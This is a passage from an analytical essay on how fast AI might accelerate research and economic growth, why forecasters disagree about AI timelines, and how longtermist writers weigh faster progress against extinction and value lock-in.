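so y must be at least 4%. The best models gain roughly 13 to 16 index points a year. AI would therefore have to raise output by some 70% to 90% a year for the loops to sustain acceleration together.

### One company's revenue and a country's GDP

No country's GDP grows like that, but an AI company's revenue can, as Microsoft's AI revenue has. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that the loop is already running at the company level. By contrast, if AI added a percentage point to US growth every year, the money loops would contribute less than 0.01 to the sum.

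This doesn't mean that AI companies have reached self-sustaining acceleration. Their revenue also grows because more customers hear about AI, because they hire salespeople and because they take business from rivals. Only the part that comes from better models belongs in y. One company can also buy more chips without affecting the price, but if every company does so at once, each dollar buys fewer chips.

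Investors can fund more AI before AI earns the revenue to pay for it. A lab that shows impressive progress can raise money for its next cluster before it has sold any product based on that progress. This works as long as investors expect the revenue to come, so AI investment can grow much faster than the economy but can also stop abruptly. Wachter and Wachter estimate how productive companies seem to expect AI to be, which is a measure of these beliefs.

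The company loop can't stay ahead of the GDP loop forever, because of the "running out of GDP" limit. At that limit, the money loops can sustain acceleration only if AI makes GDP grow fast.

Davidson and colleagues use trends in AI progress to simulate how quickly the loops could work. If AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research in other fields, their model reaches infinite growth within six years. They add that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti doubt that it would, so the six-year result is best read as what happens if AI overcomes the bottlenecks quickly.

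Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three loops, acting alone, would sustain acceleration after AI has automated the research. These subjective estimates are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops judged more likely to work are also slower, since a lab can test a new algorithm in weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the large economic loops to be slower than the research loop.

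### Low and high estimates

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. He multiplied just under 5%, the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over in that time, by an average saving of about 15% on each. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of these choices the same year and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much over the decade.

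Both are narrower than the later models because they estimate only how much AI saves on existing work. Jones and Tonetti also let AI help produce new ideas, which lead to further automation.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Modest savings on a few tasks | Under 0.1 points of extra growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Larger savings on more tasks | 0.7 points of extra growth a year |
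| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | All industries automate like computers | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | Automation comes earlier | At least 30% growth by 2040 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI automates all software research and 5% of other research | Infinite growth within six years |

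In the slow case, people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been at the old growth rate. The fast case is more sensitive to its inputs. Its projection for income in 2050 rose from 7.4 times the old trend in the March version to 23.5 times in the version Jones presented in May 2026, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040.

The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4%, about twice the actual trend, and passes 6% by 2030, so its dates are not a forecast. It does show that even an economy automating as fast as the computer industry would take decades to reach explosive growth if weak links are as strong as Jones and Tonetti think.

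Better evidence about AI capabilities may not bring these estimates together. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked experts for forecasts and found that they disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive.

GDP also misses some of what people would gain. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, and that such benefits could matter more than the effect on output. Someone who became 10% richer and lived 20 years longer would consider the improvement substantial.

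### What companies have measured so far

So far AI has changed individual tasks much more than whole companies. In a 2026 study, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Most of their firms used AI, but the large majority reported that it had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by about 1.4% over the next three years. These are executives' impressions, and for most of the period they looked back on, AI agents could not yet finish long tasks alone.

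A large effect should show up first in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it.

Weak links would produce a gap of about this size. If coding is 36% of the work behind a release and the elasticity of substitution is one half, then 2.8 times as much coding multiplies releases by 1/(0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or 1.3. The 36% was chosen to fit the gap, so this doesn't confirm the theory, but the share is believable. By the same formula, unlimited coding would raise releases by only 56%. Automating testing and planning too would raise them further, and AI agents have begun to do that work.

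Small effects now don't rule out large ones later. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race showed that they could work. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

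## Why forecasts of the pace of AI disagree

Forecasters who study the same test results expect very capable AI anywhere from 2027 to several decades from now. They disagree partly because they are forecasting different events. AI that can run a research lab might arrive years before AI that can do every office job, and either might arrive long before the economy changes much. The rest of the disagreement is about which steps between AI spending and economic growth will lead to the next.

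### What lab leaders mean by their dates

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

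In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. Legg uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Most people could not derive general relativity, so Legg's milestone should come earlier than Hassabis's, and the two forecasts are compatible.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 definition by Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which recursive self-improvement means that a technology has fully automated its own improvement. AI could reach that point while still failing at ordinary office work.

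Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but argues that it is unlikely to come true and recommends more precise predictions with earlier checkpoints.

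### The AI Futures Project

The best-known fast forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group started writing, as a co-author explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, his median had moved to 2028. By January 2026 it had moved to December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

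The scenario has held up fairly well. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%. Some things have moved faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Other predicted events haven't happened, such as the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects.

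The group's favorite forecasting method uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the method tracks uplift minus one and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. In August, the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's estimates as an uplift of 2 today and a doubling time of five months. Uplift would be 20 when a lab would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

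log₂(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting point. With an uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the wait is only 13 months. With 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, it is 44 months.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, an effect that large by that date had less than a 4% chance.

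In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

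This update relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, would put AI's contribution at a factor of only about 1.3. The group also got its earliest date, February 2027, by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, without knowing why that figure was so unlikely under the model. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but several use Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps its staff.

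### How long a task AI can finish

Forecasts like these also depend on tests measuring something close to real research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as the ones AI could complete at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubles every four to five months, AI's performance on real work is roughly two years behind its performance on tests.

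If the delay were fixed at two years, the fast forecasts could still be right about the trend. But Naam also finds that the delay is growing, because the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the forecasts are wrong about the trend as well as the date.

AI does much better than METR's tests suggest when its work is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle easily checked software tasks about 20 times as long as those it can handle in METR's tests. The author had expected a factor of about four. Only some AI research is easy to check. A lab can quickly check whether new code trains a model faster, but may need months to learn whether it chose the right research direction. The more of AI research people think is easy to check,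 the more reason they have to expect fast progress.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, expect most of the delay in AI's effects to come after the technology is developed. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world only as fast as people found uses for them and organizations adapted. The essay rejects the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

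Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make few predictions about test scores. Some readers warmed to their thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that these readers might have misunderstood it. They also explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

In the latest version, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the view harder to test because it covers the event that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

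Narayanan also doubts that automating research tasks will lead to an intelligence explosion. In a comment on Anthropic's chart of automated research tasks, Narayanan points to software engineering, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. In Narayanan's view, AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, while people still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to describe. Narayanan adds that when all researchers use the same few models, their ideas may become more alike, which could slow a field down even as each researcher gets more done.

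METR's finding is the best evidence against this argument because it measures how fast the models improved, not how many tasks AI completed. But as Lorica notes, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

### Investment across the whole economy

Another group expects AI to transform the economy completely, but only after decades of investment. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett developed this view at Epoch AI before they helped found Mechanize, a company that builds simulated work environments for training AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argues that past gains in ability required enormous increases in compute, and that the abilities AI still lacks will probably require further increases that only a much larger economy could pay for.

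Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI can automate AI research long before it automates much other work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that researchers need many of the same skills as other workers, so AI able to replace researchers could also replace many other people. On this view, the economic feedback loop matters more than the research loop, and its speed depends on how fast people can build chip factories and power plants.

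A more pessimistic view is that the spending will stop paying off. The latest report of Stanford's AI100 project, a hundred-year study of AI, concludes that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way", according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). But revenue has grown faster than expected. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. That is only about an eighth of what the five biggest spenders plan to invest this year.

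### A forecasting study and what happened next

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of what experts and superforecasters disagree about. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight experts in AI research or AI forecasting. They estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This would require the exponential growth rate to at least triple. For example, if effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it would have to grow at least a thousandfold a year in the later one.

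The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared. Supposing success at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences for society. They estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would become ten times as fast. Experts generally took rapid acceleration to mean AGI, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters thought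 physical limits and human intervention would probably prevent such a change.

The medians are fragile because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Still, the forecasts of acceleration now look low, especially the superforecasters' 8%. METR measured the doubling of Anthropic's pace against a period that began in March 2024, and Epoch AI's capabilities index had already started rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. Together, the two changes amount to nearly four times the pace before that April, or a little under three times when other developers' models are included. These figures don't settle whether the forecasts were too low, because the index is only a rough measure of effective compute and the faster pace would have to last for two years.

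Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability. It fitted several curves to past results on each measure and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months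 typically took six to 18 months.

But most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. The evidence so far therefore supports the fast forecasts on what AI can do and Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly those capabilities change the economy.

### What interest rates can show

Financial markets offer another kind of forecast, since people with money at stake should act on what they expect. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save today, and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract them. If people think they may be dead in ten years, they also have less reason to save. A simple version of the standard formula is

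r = ρ + h + g/ψ

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ is people's impatience, their preference for having things sooner.
- h is the yearly risk of extinction.
- g is the expected growth of spending per person.
- ψ is how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another.

With ρ = 1%, g = 2%, ψ = 1 and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 7%, the interest rate rises to 8%. It also rises to 8% if growth stays at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction is 5%. A high rate alone therefore could not show whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe.

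In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, because long-term real rates were low. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to around 2% in 2023 and stayed near that level through 2025. The rise is weak evidence about AI, because central banks' fight against inflation and heavy government borrowing could also have raised yields.

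The formula also leaves out uncertainty, which lowers the rate. Suppose people expect their spending either to rise by 30% next year or to fall by 16%, with equal odds. The average is still 7% growth. But a safe bond is worth most to them if their spending falls, when they need the money badly, so they will accept a low return on it. For a saver to whom an extra dollar matters half as much when spending doubles, the safe rate before impatience is

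1 / (0.5/1.30 + 0.5/0.84) − 1 ≈ 2%.

If growth of 7% were certain, it would be 7%. AI could easily create this sort of uncertainty, because workers don't know whether it will make them rich or put them out of work.

Wachter and Wachter find a similar effect in their model of AI investment. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises by about three points. Ordinary interest rates are therefore consistent with investors expecting high growth from AI, as long as they are also very unsure about that growth.

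Stock prices may be more informative. Wachter and Wachter use market valuations to estimate that, after 2030, the AI sector's productivity has about a 4% chance each year of jumping another 2.7-fold. This implies a 56% chance of at least one such jump between 2031 and 2050. If current valuations are a bubble, the estimate is too high.

### One test result, read four ways

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

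All the forecasters described above could accept these numbers and keep their views.

| View | What it trusts | What it doubts | Likely reading of the rise to 41.3% | What should change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The research loop | That bottlenecks will hold AI back for long | AI will soon do most remote work | Scores level off, or Anthropic's pace falls back to its old rate |
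| Narayanan and Kapoor | Steady progress in the lab | Quick adoption, and a leap from automated tasks to automated jobs | AI can do more of the tasks that people can specify | Companies run whole departments, or labs build new models, with almost no people |
| Erdil and Barnett | The economic feedback loop | A research loop that needs little extra compute | Automation is spreading, but doing this work everywhere needs far more chips | AI progress keeps accelerating while compute stays flat |
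| Stanford's AI100 panel | Little beyond today's abilities | That more spending will keep paying off | A better product that may still lose money | Labs pay for their growth out of profits |

Much of the case for fast progress depends on the shape of the curve. Test scores usually follow an S-curve, so it makes sense to track the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). These rose 27-fold in 13 months, from 1/39 to about 0.7. Another 27-fold rise by December 2027 would bring the score to about 95%. A much lower score by then would count against the AI Futures Project's forecast.

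An agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects is still a long way from replacing a freelancer. If a job consists of five such projects and success on each is independent, the agent gets all five right only about 1% of the time. Someone has to find and fix the mistakes, which on some jobs could take longer than doing the work without the agent. At 95% per project, the agent would get all five right 77% of the time, and many clients might stop hiring people for this kind of work. Freelancers' earnings would then be a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view than any further rise in the score.

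## Whether faster progress changes the long-run future

If the forecasts of fast progress are right, people alive in the coming decades could get new medicines and higher incomes years early. That would be a large benefit, but it might hardly change how well the long-run future goes. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to compare the near-term benefit with the long-run effect.

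Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height in any year is the value of humanity's existence in that year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. People can apply their own idea of value, as long as it makes sense to add up the values of different years. A classical utilitarian would count happiness minus suffering, while others might include knowledge or the environment. The method leaves out moral considerations that are not about value, such as unbreakable rules.

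The area could be enormous because the future could be very long. A typical species lasts about a million years, humanity is about 300,000 years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

### Four ways to change the curve

Ord describes four idealized changes:

- An advancement shifts the curve to the left, so that people reach every later stage of their development, say, a year early.
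- A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally. People do in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so their lead keeps growing.
- A gain raises the curve by the same amount in every year.
- An enhancement raises it by the same percentage in every year, so it adds most in the best years.

N is the value of a year now, E the value of a year at the end, A the value of an average year and T the number of years left. The table uses N = 1, A = 5 and E = 10, with the end date assumed fixed.

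| Change | Value added | If the future lasts a million years | If it lasts a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d years (d = 1) | (E − N) × d | 9 | 9 |
| Speed-up by a factor s (s = 1.01) | (E − A) × (1 − 1/s) × T | 49,500 | 49.5 million |
| Gain of g a year (g = 0.01) | g × T | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Enhancement by a fraction f (f = 0.01) | f × A × T | 50,000 | 50 million |

An advancement is the only kind of change considered here whose value doesn't grow with the length of the future. Advancing progress by one year replaces one year like the present with one extra year like those at the end, however long the future lasts.

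The other three are worth far more, but only if they would never have happened otherwise. Farming sped up human progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers only made it happen sooner. The phonetic alphabet was invented only once, so it may have been a true speed-up. Saving a species from extinction can count as a gain, because nobody can do it later.

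Building AI sooner looks mostly like an advancement, meaning that it brings progress forward in time. For example, OpenAI might reach some ability a few months before Google would have. Ord thought that advancing all progress by a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. Millions of AI researchers could bring progress forward by more than that, but the change would still be an advancement.

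### When the end moves too

Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that whether an advancement is good at all depends on how humanity ends. Some possible endings have a fixed date, such as an asteroid impact or the death of the sun. Others would come sooner if progress were faster. For example, if people will someday invent a weapon that kills everyone, faster progress brings that day forward along with everything else.

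In a hypothetical future that lasts only four years, life gets better every year. If there were a fifth year, life in it would be worth 50.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 140 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | – | 90 |

With a fixed end date, people give up a year worth 10 and get one worth 50, but if the end also comes earlier, they get nothing in return. Life is better in each of the first three years, but the total is lower. A speed-up has the same problem on a larger scale. In the million-year example above, a 1% speed-up that also brought the end closer would reduce the total by 49,500 instead of increasing it by that amount.

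The loss becomes a benefit if the present year contains more bad than good. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives, and that progress will end that suffering, has a reason to want faster progress.

Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that his argument doesn't show that progress is bad. But the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives isn't enough to show that it is good overall, because that evidence doesn't show whether progress has also brought the end closer. Ord thinks economists missed this problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever, so there is always a later, better year to bring forward.

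Even a modest chance of a fixed end date can be enough to justify progress. If p is that chance, an advancement is good on average when

p × (E − N) > (1 − p) × N, or p > N / E.

With the numbers in the table, p must be above 10/50, or 20%. If the final year would be ten times as good as the present one, a p of 10% is enough. Ord considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* similarly argues that people should bet on futures with fixed end dates. It holds that most of the value lies in those futures, because a civilization that lasts until some outside event ends it has probably spread widely and governed itself well. However, the essay compares the total value of the two kinds of future, while the formula depends on the value of the last year. A billion mediocre years can add up to a great deal of value even if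 one more would add little. The essay also concedes that going faster may itself make an early end more likely, in which case p isn't a fixed number that people can simply bet on.

### Hurrying through danger

Faster progress might instead make an early end less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk comes from living with a dangerous level of technology, as people have lived with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an AI with unknown effects.

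Faster progress reduces state risk, which is the risk that builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous period. If such a period carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts 50 years, humanity has a 61% chance of getting through it (0.99⁵⁰). If faster progress cuts the period to 25 years, the chance rises to 78%. Stopping progress during the period is the worst choice, because the 1% annual risk then continues until a catastrophe happens.

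Transition risk, by contrast, does not necessarily depend on the speed of progress. Ten inventions that each carry a 5% risk leave about a 60% chance of survival whether they take a decade or a century. But faster progress lowers that chance if trying several inventions at once is more dangerous than trying them one by one.

A second argument for growth is that richer people have more to lose and less need for extra income, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

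Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. In one of their examples, policy improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, and the yearly risk is the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of lasting forever. If technology grows faster than in proportion to time, the chance is zero. They consider this sort of policy failure extreme.

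Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, is less willing to assume good policy. A comment reproduced with *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the work, quotes his objection that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. Countries and companies that fear falling behind may accept risks that a single planner would reject. The argument for hurrying is also weakest for AI, because much of the worry about AI concerns the transition itself.

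*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes three rough estimates for biology: a 25% chance that experts are right about the scale of the danger, a 50% chance that science can still affect when the danger starts, and a 50% chance that faster science can't also get people to safety sooner. Multiplying these gives a 6.25% chance that faster science raises extinction risk. The paper concludes that people can usually set extinction aside when they judge ways to accelerate science. That conclusion seems too quick, because a 6% chance of making extinction more likely could outweigh a near-certain benefit if the future is long enough.

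Ord accepts that progress could lengthen the future but says its supporters still have to show that it would. Natural extinction risk is already low, perhaps below one in a thousand per century, and the larger risks come from technologies that progress created. Arguing that progress makes the future longer would also be new for its supporters, who usually argue that it makes life better.

### If the curve levels off, or people discount the future

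Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the timing of progress hardly matters in the long run. Growth can't continue for millions of years, so people will eventually have little left to discover. If the world of 1800 had suddenly had everything the world of 1900 had, life in the nineteenth century would have been much better, but the same history would then have followed a hundred years early. Christiano thinks it matters more whether people's ability to solve problems grows faster than their ability to create them.

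Ord replies that an advancement can still be worth a lot. If people reach the plateau a year sooner and the end date is fixed, they get an extra year at the plateau in place of a year like today, and that year could be very good if civilization has spread to billions of worlds. But its value doesn't grow with the length of the plateau, so Ord agrees with Christiano that other changes matter more than timing.

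Others object that people may reasonably give less weight to the distant future. If each year in the four-year example gets 80% as much weight as the year before, the original future is worth 65.7 and the faster one, which ends earlier, is worth 69.6. Faster progress is then a gain, though it was a loss when every year had equal weight.

Ord distinguishes several reasons for discounting. Economists discount money because later generations will probably be richer and need it less, but that is no reason to discount their happiness. They also discount because people may not be around to benefit, a risk the end date already accounts for. The remaining reason is pure impatience. In experiments, people seem roughly indifferent to when benefits reach others, such as their children or future generations. Ord describes a case for progress that relies on impatience as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

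Discounting the future doesn't clearly favor faster AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls discounting "a double-edged sword" because it gives less weight to both the later benefits of AI and the later risk of extinction. The paper finds that if each doubling of income improves life less than the one before, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

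### Astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), the best-known comparison of speed and safety, begins by estimating how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

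Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even though the losses from delay seem to argue overwhelmingly for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of the future. If that future would last a billion years, the reduction is worth a delay of ten million years.

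How long a delay is justified depends mostly on the length of the future being considered. The same percentage point justifies a delay of about one year for someone who cares about only the next 100 years, and 10,000 years for someone who cares about the next million.

Extinction might also be a smaller loss than Bostrom assumes. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that another species on Earth might build a civilization after humans, or aliens might eventually settle this part of space. MacAskill suggests this could make preventing extinction 75% less valuable. That would reduce Bostrom's ten million years to 2.5 million, which is still far longer than any delay under discussion.

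Bostrom's conclusion is much less secure for people who care mainly about those already alive. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills billions of people, not because it prevents trillions of later lives. Delay is also much worse, since many people may die of old age before advanced technology could save them. Bostrom says that someone with this view must balance the risk of extinction against the deaths that would occur during a delay. Models of the best launch date for AI are attempts to solve this problem.

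### Surviving and flourishing

Bostrom's comparison is about whether humanity has a long future, but surviving futures could also differ greatly in quality. As an illustration, MacAskill (2025) supposes in *Better Futures* that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a typical surviving future would be only 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

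These figures measure the most that could be gained and don't account for how hard the gains would be to achieve. MacAskill thinks quality is probably harder to improve than survival and gives the two roughly equal priority. The 10% is also debatable, and someone who expects a surviving future to be 80% as good as the best possible one would put the potential gain at 16% for each.

Improving the future, if humanity survives, is what Ord calls an enhancement, and its value grows with the length of the future. A burst of AI-driven growth would matter far more in the long run if it changed the quality of the future, or the chance of having one, than if it only made the same future arrive sooner. Such growth could affect either one by changing which technologies come first, who holds power at a critical time and how long people have to respond.

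### Which technologies come first

Differential technological development, an idea from Bostrom, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose scientists would learn to make a deadly virus in ten years and a good defense against it in 13. Speeding up work on the defense would shorten the three-year gap.

| What goes twice as fast | Virus | Defense | Years without a defense |
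|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 13 | 3 |
| Everything | Year 5 | Year 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the virus research | Year 5 | Year 13 | 8 |
| Only the defense research | Year 10 | Year 6.5 | 0 |

Speeding up everything helps a little, for the reason Trammell and Aschenbrenner give. But speeding up only the defense removes the gap, and speeding up only the virus research makes it much worse.

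AI is unlikely to speed up everything equally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, because safety is more difficult to measure. This is a real concern because AI does best on work that a computer can check. But some defensive work, such as finding and fixing software bugs, is also easy to check.

Choosing the right technologies in advance can be hard. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* gives the example of early nuclear physicists, who could not have known how much their research would change the risks humanity faces. Some dangers may also have no adequate defense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology because defenses would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier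 to build than to stop.

Ord argues that if advancing everything together is bad but advancing some parts is good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. The best policy might then be to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some science and technology, a conclusion many supporters of progress would dislike.

### Who holds power when values become fixed

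Lock-in is an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run. MacAskill takes this definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In value lock-in, the feature is the set of values that powerful people or AIs hold. Society could still change afterwards, but only within a much narrower range.

No ruler has yet made their values permanent, partly because rulers die and can't choose what their successors will believe. An essay from Forethought describes how advanced AI could remove that limit. A government that dominated the world could train an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions drifted, the government could reload the original to check them, as if today's judges could ask the framers of the US Constitution what they meant.

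A government could make its power permanent in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Rapid growth makes such dominance easier to reach. If two countries' economies both double every 25 years, a six-month lead makes one only 1.4% larger than the other. The same lead makes it twice as large if they double every six months, and 64 times as large if they double every month. A small lead at the start of an intelligence explosion could therefore determine who sets the rules.

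MacAskill personally estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The lock-in scenario depends on AI that keeps its goals for centuries, which nobody knows how to build. Lock-in is still a stronger reason than economic growth to think that AI could change the long-run future, because its effects would not fade.

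### Time to respond

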